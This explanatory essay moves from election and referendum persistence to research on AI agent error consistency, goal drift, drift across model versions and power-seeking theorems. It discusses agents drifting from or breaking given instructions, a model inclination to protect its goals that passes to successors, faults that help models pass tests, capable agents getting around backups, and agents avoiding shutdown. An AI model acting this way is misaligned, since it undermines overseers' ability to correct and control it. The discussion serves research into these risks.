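The effect helps whichever party wins, so narrow victories by Republicans and Democrats can still offset each other across the country, but the averaging takes longer. If the effect fades as in the example with two kinds of district, ten successive elections in an evenly divided district average out only about as well as three independent ones would. Fowler and Hall suggest that this helps explain why one party has controlled Congress for long periods while the public was almost evenly divided. They also found that the effect has declined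 somewhat in recent years.

### Laws decided by close votes

Laws can outlast the careers of the people who passed them, even though few people keep campaigning for a law after it has passed. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who did this research at Stanford, traced what later happened to more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He summarized his findings in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), written under the name zdgroff.

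Freitas-Groff also used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that barely passed a referendum with those that barely failed. Each vote finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50%. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum makes a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed are in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

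Most policies that narrowly pass or fail therefore have the same status a century later. But rejections are reversed more often than acceptances. Nearly 40% of the rejected policies later became law, while only a little over 20% of the accepted ones were no longer in force. If 100 policies barely passed and 100 barely failed, the number in force would rise from 100 to nearly 120 over a century.

Many of the rejected policies passed within a few years or decades, and then the number levelled off. If adoption stayed exactly twice as likely as removal, the share of proposals in force would approach two-thirds, where adoptions and removals would balance. The number of laws can still grow without limit if people keep making new proposals, because each batch leaves more laws in force than the original votes created.

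The referendum results suggest that the number of laws tends to grow, but not that law moves to the left or right. Freitas-Groff found very similar results for policies of different political orientations and on different topics, so one side's victories in close votes last about as long as the other's. If each side wins its share of those votes, laws should accumulate on both sides. A larger number of laws also does not necessarily mean a more active government, because a law may cap taxes or forbid officials to do something.

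He estimates that the effect has a half-life of about 50 years, but points out that the rate of decline falls with time. If the rate stayed constant, an effect of 40 points after one century would shrink to 16 after two, but he expects considerably more to remain. He also estimates that passing a policy probably keeps it in force for at least 100 additional years on average, whereas charities that fund political campaigns have often assumed about five.

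The estimate of 100 years relies partly on extrapolation. The effect falls from 100 points to about 40 over the first century, fastest at the beginning, so that century accounts for between 40 and 70 of the additional years. The rest would have to come later, and few of the referendums are old enough to provide data on that period.

### Why old laws survive

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of laws to declining attention. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest later returns to a more normal level. Changing the law would then require somebody to take up the issue again, and few people do. He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy or that policies create their own support, for example by leading those who benefit to organize to protect them. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile from Stanford's social science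 institute, IRiSS, describes a formal model he built around these changes in political interest.

This explanation fits the fact that rejections persist as well as approvals do. A group organized to defend an existing law would explain only why approved policies survive. The size of a policy's effects, as judged either by Freitas-Groff or by official cost forecasts, made no difference to how long the vote mattered. Votes mattered for less time when a policy directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the campaign. People are most likely to keep thinking about those policies.

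Close votes may slightly overstate the lasting effect of passage for policies in general. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passage after a century was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because such policies are likely to pass eventually. But supporters of a policy that barely fails often try again, which reduces the measured difference between passing and failing. Assuming that passage has the same effect on every attempt, he estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance that the policy is in place later by about 60 percentage points.

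Some supporters revise a failed proposal before trying again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined local referendums on preserving land. It found no systematic pattern of changes among municipalities whose first referendum had failed, but voters seemed to respond favourably to revised proposals.

Being able to revise a decision matters most where people can negotiate over amounts. Freitas-Groff found signs that votes on taxes have less lasting effects, and that proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. In these cases, he says, the outcome of a vote might not affect whether some version eventually passes. Because a tax rate can move part of the way back, while a yes-or-no decision leaves one side with nothing, the claim that opposing actions cancel out is more plausible for tax rates and budgets than for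 bans and permissions.

A law can also remain in force after it has stopped making a difference. Partly for this reason, Vasco Grilo, who commented on Freitas-Groff's post, thought that it overstated the effects of changing a policy. Freitas-Groff replied that such factors might justify counting 50 to 100 years of effects instead of 150, but not 5 or 10. Grilo then suggested measuring results such as the number of caged hens, not just whether a law about cages still exists, because the hens might have left their cages anyway due to market changes or a different law. In his study, Freitas-Groff found that measured persistence rose when he excluded arguably obsolete policies, because legislatures often remove obsolete laws.

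### Whether government grows by a ratchet

If laws usually last because attention moves on, an emergency might have unusually lasting effects. It produces many new laws and taxes at once, and afterwards people want to think about something else. In their 1961 study of British public spending, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman made the related argument that in normal times governments can raise only as much tax as people will tolerate. A war increases that amount, they argued, and when military spending falls, governments use some of the revenue for other purposes.

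British public spending rose from about an eighth of national income before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s. Part of the increase paid for lasting costs of the war, namely interest on war debts and pensions for the wounded. That part is not evidence of a ratchet in which the war made voters more tolerant of taxes.

US federal spending after the Second World War is harder to reconcile with the theory. It rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to above 40% during the war, then fell to about 11% by 1948. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. Measured in dollars, however, part of the increase in spending lasted. Federal spending in 1948 was still about three times its 1940 level, because both prices and output had grown.

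Spending rose again during the Korean War and has stayed above 15% of output since. The Cold War and large peacetime programmes such as Medicare explain this better than the Second World War does. The pandemic also raised federal spending temporarily, from about 21% of output in 2019 to about 31% in 2020, before it fell to about 23% by 2023. A growing number of pensioners and higher interest payments would have raised spending anyway, so the remaining two-point increase is not clearly a result of the emergency.

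Robert Higgs's version of the theory, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), is less concerned with spending than with governments' authority. To pay for the Second World War, the United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943, and it still does. A crisis measure that has ended can also influence later ones. The federal government created the War Finance Corporation in 1918, closed it in the 1920s, and used it as a model in 1932 for an agency that lent money during the Depression. Congress closed that agency too, in the 1950s.

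Higgs's version fits these facts better than the claim about spending, but it is harder to test because authority has no measure comparable to annual budget figures. Individual examples can't settle the question, since some wartime powers survived and others, such as rationing and price controls, ended. A fair test would list every power introduced in a crisis and record what happened to each. Until someone does this for many crises, the evidence supports a partial ratchet, in which most of the spending and many of the powers disappear but some important powers remain.

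### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force if nobody acts. The clause also brings the subject back to the legislature's attention, which should help if laws survive mainly through neglect.

Whether a renewal requirement makes a difference depends on how often legislatures refuse to renew. Suppose a law comes up for renewal every five years and has a 90% chance of passing each time. It has a 66% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 12% chance of lasting a century. If the chance of renewal is 99%, about 82% of such laws will last a century, about the same as for the referendum policies that barely passed.

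Britain's income tax formally expires every April unless Parliament renews it. Parliament introduced the tax in 1799 to pay for war with France, abolished it in 1816 after the war had ended, and brought it back in 1842 for three years. It has renewed the tax every time since. The government now depends on the revenue, so refusing renewal would be far more disruptive than it would have been in 1845.

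Some American sunset clauses have had more effect. In 1994, Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Opponents might have struggled to repeal the ban, but they only had to block its renewal. In 2001, Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

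Legislators sometimes give a law an expiry date for reasons other than wanting to reconsider it. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire after 2010, largely because Senate rules restrict measures that add to long-term deficits. By then, letting them expire would have meant a visible tax increase for millions of people. Congress extended them for two years and later made most of them permanent.

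Sunset laws, which close a government agency unless the legislature votes to keep it, have a mixed record. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and more than thirty other states followed within a few years. Reviewing every agency took a lot of time, and several states later suspended or repealed their laws. Texas kept its system and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies since 1977. Staff of a permanent commission there study each agency before the vote, so legislators don't have to rely only on what the agency and its supporters tell them.

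## How much the aims of AI agents vary, and whether the variation averages out

Unlike politicians who pass opposing laws, an AI agent can take opposing actions without any disagreement about what it should achieve, because a language model may respond differently to the same request. Random differences might average out over many requests, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistakes will add up.

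### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same task many times and measured how much of its error was bias and how much was variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The average squared error equals bias² + variance.

Suppose a company needs 100 chairs, and an agent asked to calculate the number answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average answer is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Each answer is 10 away from the average, so the variance is also 100. The average squared error is therefore 200, half of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its average answer is correct but individual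 answers are wrong.

A score close to 1 doesn't establish the cancellation claim, because even a small bias matters over many actions. If an agent repeats a task and its errors add up, the bias produces drift and the variance produces random scatter. Drift equals scatter when the number of repetitions equals the variance divided by the squared bias, and after that most of the accumulated error is systematic. This point comes at 9 repetitions when error incoherence is 0.9, and at 99 when it is 0.99.

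Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the programming problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They did this work in summer 2025, so the models are now several generations old.

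### Longer tasks and larger models

In every setting, error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions.

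Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than a cause of its inconsistency.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

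Hägele and colleagues compare inconsistent errors to industrial accidents, and point out that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. They do not claim that the errors cancel out, but they conclude that failures on long tasks are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That counts against one route to strong optimization, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change in one direction.

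For example, suppose a company repeatedly asks an agent to delete archived files from before 2015. Half the time the agent deletes files from before 2014, and half the time it deletes files from before 2016. The average cutoff is correct, so all of the error is variance. A later run can delete the 2014 files that the earlier cutoff leaves in the archive, but the later cutoff permanently deletes the 2015 files. After ten runs, the 2015 files have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

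### Criticisms of the measure

Error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence is almost 1, although it makes hardly any errors. One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change between runs and over time. This is a reasonable answer about goals, but it doesn't show that the errors' effects would offset each other.

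In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem. They invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

| How the nine answers divide | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
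| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model that answers at random. On multiple-choice questions, the formula in effect treats the model's most common answer as its average. If that answer is correct, the bias is zero and every mistake counts as variance, however rare.

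For a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model attempts ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on five of them and is right eight times out of ten on each of the other five. It makes 60 mistakes and departs from its usual answer 10 times, so it scores 0.17. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right nine times out of ten on each of the other nine. It makes 19 mistakes and departs from its usual answer 9 times, so it scores 0.47. The larger model's score is almost three times as high because it makes fewer consistent mistakes.

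Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. This undermines the claim that larger models are sometimes less consistent. Graham and colleagues did not re-test the finding about length, and the same flaw doesn't obviously explain it, because models are less accurate on questions that take them longer, which should push the score down.

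The finding about length has another weakness. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a longer argument may be able to support more of the possible answers. If a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two options and a long one to any of the four, longer attempts at that question will vary more regardless of the model.

Another criticism is that variance combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look up needed information, or have learned the wrong priorities. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues accept that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem. The cause affects whether errors can cancel. If an agent forgets a request to delete a file, somebody can ask again, but repeating an order to keep a file won't restore it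 if the agent forgot the order and deleted the file.

In response to the LessWrong post, an author agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author added that the paper had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The second question is especially important for cancellation. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each of which moves some total up or down by one. If it chooses a direction at random each time, the total typically moves by 10. If it chooses at random once and then sticks to that choice, the total always moves by 100. Both agents average zero over many runs, so comparing their averages would miss the difference.

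### Tests of newer models and of agents with tools

Graham and colleagues also ran a new test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5. They asked each model each of 175 questions 20 times and had another AI model group the answers into incompatible positions. To rule out innocent reasons for variation, they chose clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One question was whether it was fine to drive home after four beers.

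The models rarely contradicted themselves. The variety in their answers to a question was equivalent, on average, to an even split between 1.06 positions, where 1 means complete agreement. All 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This suggests that some of the variation in earlier studies came from unclear questions or from choices the model was indifferent to. It does not show that the models would behave consistently as agents, because they had no tools and took no actions. Where a model is consistent, its copies will tend to make the same errors, so those errors are less likely to average out.

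Agents also vary in how they use tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Agents usually picked the same tools in the same order, but varied in the inputs they gave each tool. Variation in the choice or order of tools affected success, while variation in the inputs had no significant effect. But two runs can both succeed at the assigned task and still leave different states behind. For example, both can call the same deletion tool with different file names, and so destroy different files.

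Small differences in what a tool returns can also make repeated runs of an agent diverge, even if the model chooses its outputs deterministically, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026).

### Voting on plans or carrying them all out

Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers before using any of them reduces variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averages of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of single answers, but averaging did not reduce the bias.

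Some researchers call this approach impractical for agents acting in the world, because the agents usually can't return to the earlier state and try again. Averaging before acting removes variation from the decision, but if agents carry out several conflicting decisions, the effects of each remain unless a later one reverses them.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting one of three folders. Folder A holds duplicates, while B and C each hold files that exist nowhere else. Each time the company asks for a plan, the agent proposes deleting A with 80% probability, B with 10% and C with 10%. The company can collect five plans and act only if at least three agree, or it can carry out all five in turn. For comparison, suppose each plan instead chooses the folder where new files should go, replacing the previous setting.

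| What the company does | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder named in a single plan | 20% |
| Deletes a folder only if most of five plans name it | 2% |
| Carries out five plans, each replacing the previous setting | 20% |
| Carries out five plans, each deleting a folder | 67% |

The first, second and fourth rows give the chance of losing a folder of unique files, and the third gives the chance of ending with the wrong setting. With voting, the agent deletes the duplicates 94% of the time and does nothing about 4% of the time because no folder gets three votes. When each plan replaces the previous one, only the final plan affects the result, but when each plan deletes a folder, a single mistake in five attempts is enough to lose unique files.

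These figures assume that the errors are independent. If one misunderstanding affected all five plans 20% of the time, every row would be 20%. Shared errors are therefore worse than independent ones for a company that votes and better for one that carries out every plan, as with the ten departments that could each delete an archive.

An agent can still generate several proposals and vote on them before each action, since proposing a deletion doesn't delete anything. This takes several times as much computing, but it may be worthwhile for the few actions that nobody can undo. Voting doesn't help with requests from different departments, however, because they aren't repeated attempts to answer one question, and usually nobody collects them and takes a vote before the agent acts.

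### Goal drift during a long run

An agent's aim can also change during a run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them towards a competing goal. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Drift was associated with a tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the run, which grew as the text got longer.

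If agents are pressured in only one direction, we can't tell whether they would drift equally far in the other. But their tendency to copy their own earlier actions suggests that drift reinforces itself, because each action adds to the record they later imitate. Agents under different pressures might still drift in different directions, leaving their average goal unchanged even though most of them had moved away from their original goals.

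Menon, Saebo and colleagues used the same trading simulation for *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and found that newer models largely resisted the pressure. But when these models continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many drifted too. Replacing an agent partway through a task may therefore not undo its drift if the new agent reads the old one's work.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), by Saebo and colleagues, tests symmetry more directly. They gave coding agents instructions that either conflicted with or supported values such as security or privacy. The agents were more likely to break the instructions that conflicted with these values. This drift won't average out across agents that share the same values, although many people would welcome drift toward security or privacy.

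### Drift across model versions

Developers replace their models every few months, and each new version may differ from the last in unintended ways. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argue that random changes across versions can add up to a shift in one direction. This requires changes in that direction to last longer than changes in the other, which could happen if AI systems help to train their successors. A system inclined to protect its own goals might pass on that inclination, whereas a system without it would have no particular reason to keep it out of the next version.

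Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of acquiring this inclination if its predecessor lacked it, and a 0.5% chance of losing it if its predecessor had it. In the long run, 80% of versions will have it, compared with 50% if both chances were 2%. The difference appears slowly. If the starting version lacks the inclination, the tenth version after it has an 18% chance of having it with the unequal chances and a 17% chance with the equal ones. A developer couldn't distinguish the two cases by looking at ten versions of one model.

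One objection is that developers can reverse these changes unusually well, because they can keep every earlier version of a model and return to it, or retrain the model from its original data. Another is that training is mostly deliberate, so what developers reward may matter far more than random changes. Developers also test new versions and correct the faults they find. These are good reasons to doubt a steady drift in anything that tests can detect. They are less convincing for a fault that helps a model pass the tests, because developers would notice and correct the opposite fault but leave this one in place.

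Graham and colleagues provide some evidence about the effects of further training, though not about successive commercial releases. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 on narrow material, such as insecure computer code or politically slanted answers about economics. These copies contradicted themselves more than standard models did. After training on insecure code, a model's answers were as varied as an even split between about 2.4 positions per question. All the changes were toward less consistency, perhaps because a model that rarely contradicts itself has little room to improve. When the researchers mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into the economics training, the models were again as consistent as the original. Developers can therefore prevent at least some one-way changes, if they know to look for them.

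### An experiment with many agents

The cancellation claim is about the net effect of many agents with conflicting tasks on a shared environment, which nobody appears to have measured. The consistency studies compare separate attempts by one model, and the goal-drift experiments follow individual agents. Even if every agent's aims varied symmetrically, neither kind of study would show how much of one agent's work other agents could undo.

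A simulated office would be enough for a first test. Researchers could give twenty agents opposing tasks in pairs, so that one stores documents while another deletes them, one grants permissions while another revokes them, and one buys equipment while another returns it. Every run would start with the same files, accounts and permissions. The researchers would then compare three versions of the office:

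1. Every action has an exact inverse that any agent can use, including full refunds and recovery of deleted files.
2. Some actions are harder to undo than others, as in a real office. Deleted files are gone, for example, and returned equipment earns only a partial refund.
3. The researchers reverse those inequalities where they can. Agents can recover any deleted file, for example, but they can't delete some of the files they create.

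In each version, the agents would see the results of one another's work, so they could push a quantity back if it moved too far. In half the runs, the researchers would swap the models and the wording used for the two sides of each pair, in case one side was simply more persistent. They would also run some offices in which permissions and subscriptions expire, to see whether the changes level off.

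After every 100 actions, the researchers would record how many of the original documents still existed, how much money was left, and how many permissions the agents held. Counting only the total number of files would miss lost documents that new ones had replaced. How fast each change grew would help distinguish drift from random scatter.

The experiment would need many repetitions because, in the earlier example where 99% of removals work, a single run of 10,000 requests would hide the gain of 50 records in a scatter of about 100. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the scatter to about 10, making the gain detectable. If a lasting change appeared only in the second and third offices, and in opposite directions, unequal reversal would be the likely cause. If it also appeared in the first office, the agents must have pushed more in one direction, whether through a shared bias, goal drift or greater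 persistence on one side.

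## Whether lasting change in one direction amounts to optimization

If researchers ran this experiment and found that documents disappeared and permissions piled up in the office with unequal reversal, whichever agents they used, they would have shown a lasting change in a steady direction. Optimization also requires that the steps happened because of where they led, which this result would not show. A process can produce such a change without any objective, and genetics has a well-studied example.

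### Muller's ratchet

In an asexual population, each individual inherits its genes, including any harmful mutations, from a single parent. New mutations keep appearing, but they so rarely reverse an earlier mutation exactly that most models ignore the possibility. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations are called the least-loaded class. If by chance they die out without leaving any offspring free of new mutations, no later generation can restore that class. The individuals with the next-fewest mutations then become the least-loaded class, until that class is also lost by chance. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, and each loss of a class is called a "click".

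*Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* (Metzger and Eule, 2013) describes the standard model of Muller's ratchet, which John Haigh first analysed. A population has *N* individuals, each offspring gains an average of *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces its carrier's reproduction by a fraction *s*. Mutation raises the average number of harmful mutations per individual, while selection lowers it because individuals with more of them reproduce less. In a very large population, the two balance when the average individual carries *U*/*s* mutations. The number per individual then follows a Poisson distribution, so a share exp(−*U*/*s*) of the population carries none. The group with the fewest mutations therefore has an expected size of *N*·exp(−*U*/*s*).

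With *N* = 10,000, *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the average individual carries five mutations and only about 67 individuals carry none. Chance can eliminate 67 individuals much more easily than 10,000. If each mutation were half as harmful, the average individual would carry ten, and the expected number carrying none would be less than one. According to Metzger and Eule, the exact rate of clicking is hard to calculate because chance changes in the least-loaded class interact with the rest of the population.

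Natural selection is the only part of this process that resembles optimization, and it favours individuals with fewer mutations. The lasting change, an accumulation of mutations, therefore goes against it. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* describes a phase in which the population repeatedly loses its fittest class, so the average number of mutations rises steadily. A population carrying many mutations may then shrink, which makes further losses of the fittest class more likely, and eventually die out.

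Recombination, which mixes genes from different individuals, can stop the ratchet. If one parent has a harmful mutation in one gene and the other parent has one in a different gene, some of their offspring will inherit undamaged versions of both genes. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models a population of 1,000 plants that reproduce almost entirely asexually. A recombination rate of 6% restored the least-loaded class within one generation cycle. Without recombination, the ratchet would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula used.

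Bacteria can get a similar benefit by taking up DNA from dead cells, according to *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet*, and larger populations need to do so less often. The dead cells are rather like an office's old backups. An office without backups could still rebuild a clean document by comparing several damaged copies, as long as their errors differ.

| Process | Leaves things different | Moves a quantity steadily one way | Happens because of where it leads |
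|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requests to rearrange shared folders | Yes | No | No |
| Muller's ratchet | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent building the largest archive it can | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why a ratchet is weaker than an optimizer

An optimizer can respond to obstacles. If a company told a capable agent to delete as much data as possible and then turned on backups, the agent might delete the backups too. But if data are disappearing only because nobody can undo deletions, turning on backups ends the loss.

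Grace calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push towards some outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines one built entirely from fixed responses, which could reliably tidy a house but would never look for a new way to do it. A thermostat is at the low end of her scale. A ratchet is weaker still, because it doesn't adjust to how far the quantity has moved, whereas a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

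An optimizer also finds options that a ratchet would not. In the office where 90% of removals work, 10,000 requests add about 500 records. An agent that wanted as many records as possible could add one with every request, or write a program that created millions. The ratchet would also add 10,000 records after about 200,000 requests, so the number of records added isn't enough to distinguish the two. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of options is bound to contain strategies that work against the searcher's purpose, which is part of what makes strong optimization dangerous. A ratchet has no particular tendency to find these strategies because it doesn't search.

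The effects of asymmetric reversibility also point in different directions. Used disk space and permissions increase, while money and unique documents decrease. Laws accumulate without shifting politically to the left or right. You could invent a measure that all these changes increase, such as the number of unreversed actions, but you could do that for any sequence of events.

### When the changes that last give control

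Lasting change in one direction could be a concern because the changes that last may be the ones that give an agent control. Suppose an agent has 100 permissions, ten of which let it influence the company's yearly review of access. Each review removes half of the ordinary permissions but only a tenth of the influential ones. After five reviews, the agent has about three ordinary permissions and six influential ones. The influential share has risen from 10% to about 68%, although nobody wanted the agent to have more influence.

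This resembles natural selection, because the permissions that survive have a feature that helped them survive. But the reviews created no new permissions, and the agent has fewer influential ones than it started with. Natural selection can do much more because the survivors reproduce. If the agent could use its influence to gain one new influential permission for every five it held before each review, their number would grow by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). This would be a weak form of optimization for influence, even if no person or agent wanted that result. So whether a ratchet turns into optimization depends largely on whether the changes that last affect which changes happen next.

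Harm doesn't require even this much. A company that has spent all its money on restocking fees is bankrupt whether or not anyone was trying to bankrupt it. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Backups and expiry dates should work against a ratchet, but a capable agent with a reason to avoid them may get around them.

### A small component common to many objectives

Steady change can also happen without a ratchet if objectives that mostly conflict share a small component. The records office and the privacy office disagree about which documents to keep, but both might find the agent more useful if it could open more folders.

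Suppose each step moves a total up or down by 1 at random, and also moves it by 0.01 in a direction that every objective shares. The shared movement is a drift, so it eventually exceeds the random scatter, as the drift from unequal reversal does. In this example, both reach 100 after 10,000 steps.

A component this small is hard to notice in the objectives. If someone compared two steps by multiplying them together, the random parts would average zero and the shared parts would contribute only 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in 10,000. The cause can't be inferred from the total either, because balanced requests would also produce an average gain of 0.01 per request if 98% of removals worked.

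The common component may be a need for the same resource. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the world consists of regions filled with bits, each of which is 1, 0 or disordered. An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a disordered bit and spends a unit by turning a 0 into a 1. Disordered bits stay disordered. Each agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

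Suppose two agents each value a different region, and each region has fifty 1s and fifty 0s. In every round, each agent takes energy from the other's region and spends it in its own. After 50 rounds, each region still has fifty 1s, so neither agent has gained or lost by its own measure. But the agents have permanently used up all the 0s they needed to add more 1s, leaving fifty disordered bits in their place. This lasting change serves neither agent, even though both were optimizing.

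### The power-seeking theorems

Researchers have long suggested that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation and has more resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

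Turner and colleagues compare actions without assuming that the agent has any particular goal. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. One action tends to be better than another if it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffles.

In their main example, an agent can shut down permanently, go left or go right. It can then stay indefinitely in one state on the left or either of two on the right, so counting shutdown, it has four possible resting places. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it will usually go to whichever of the four has the highest reward. Randomly shuffling the rewards makes each equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best in about a quarter of cases and going right in about half. Shutdown's share is slightly under a quarter because the agent can also alternate between two states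 on the left, which sometimes beats all four resting places. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, whatever the original rewards.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many possible goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

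(1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two resting places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

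One of their results limits how much power an agent can lose by taking a reversible step. If an agent can move from one state to another and back, in one step each way, the difference in power between the states is at most (1 − *γ*) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent therefore loses hardly any power by taking a step it can immediately undo. Big losses come from steps it can't quickly undo, so irreversibility can give agents with different goals a reason to prefer the same actions.

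The shared preference is for keeping options open, which differs from what a ratchet produces. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through a room will tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because that would reduce its options. By the same reasoning, an agent would avoid wasting money or a document it might need later, but a ratchet can use up both.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in models with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

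### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that theorems like these support the claim that AI systems will seize enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that something is useful for many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will do so regardless of the harm to others. Even under Turner and colleagues' definition of power, an agent could shut itself down because it values shutdown most.

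Thorstad also objects to treating every shuffle as equally relevant, since designers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, and in most shuffles of these acts' moral values, one of the last three would come out best. We can't infer from this what a reasonably decent person will do. He thinks the agents in these models can overpower humanity but are too simple to consider the reasons against it.

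The counts also depend on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and there were three resting places elsewhere, the best resting place would be in Dreamland for about 97% of the shuffles. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then go there and stay, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would not do this because it would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

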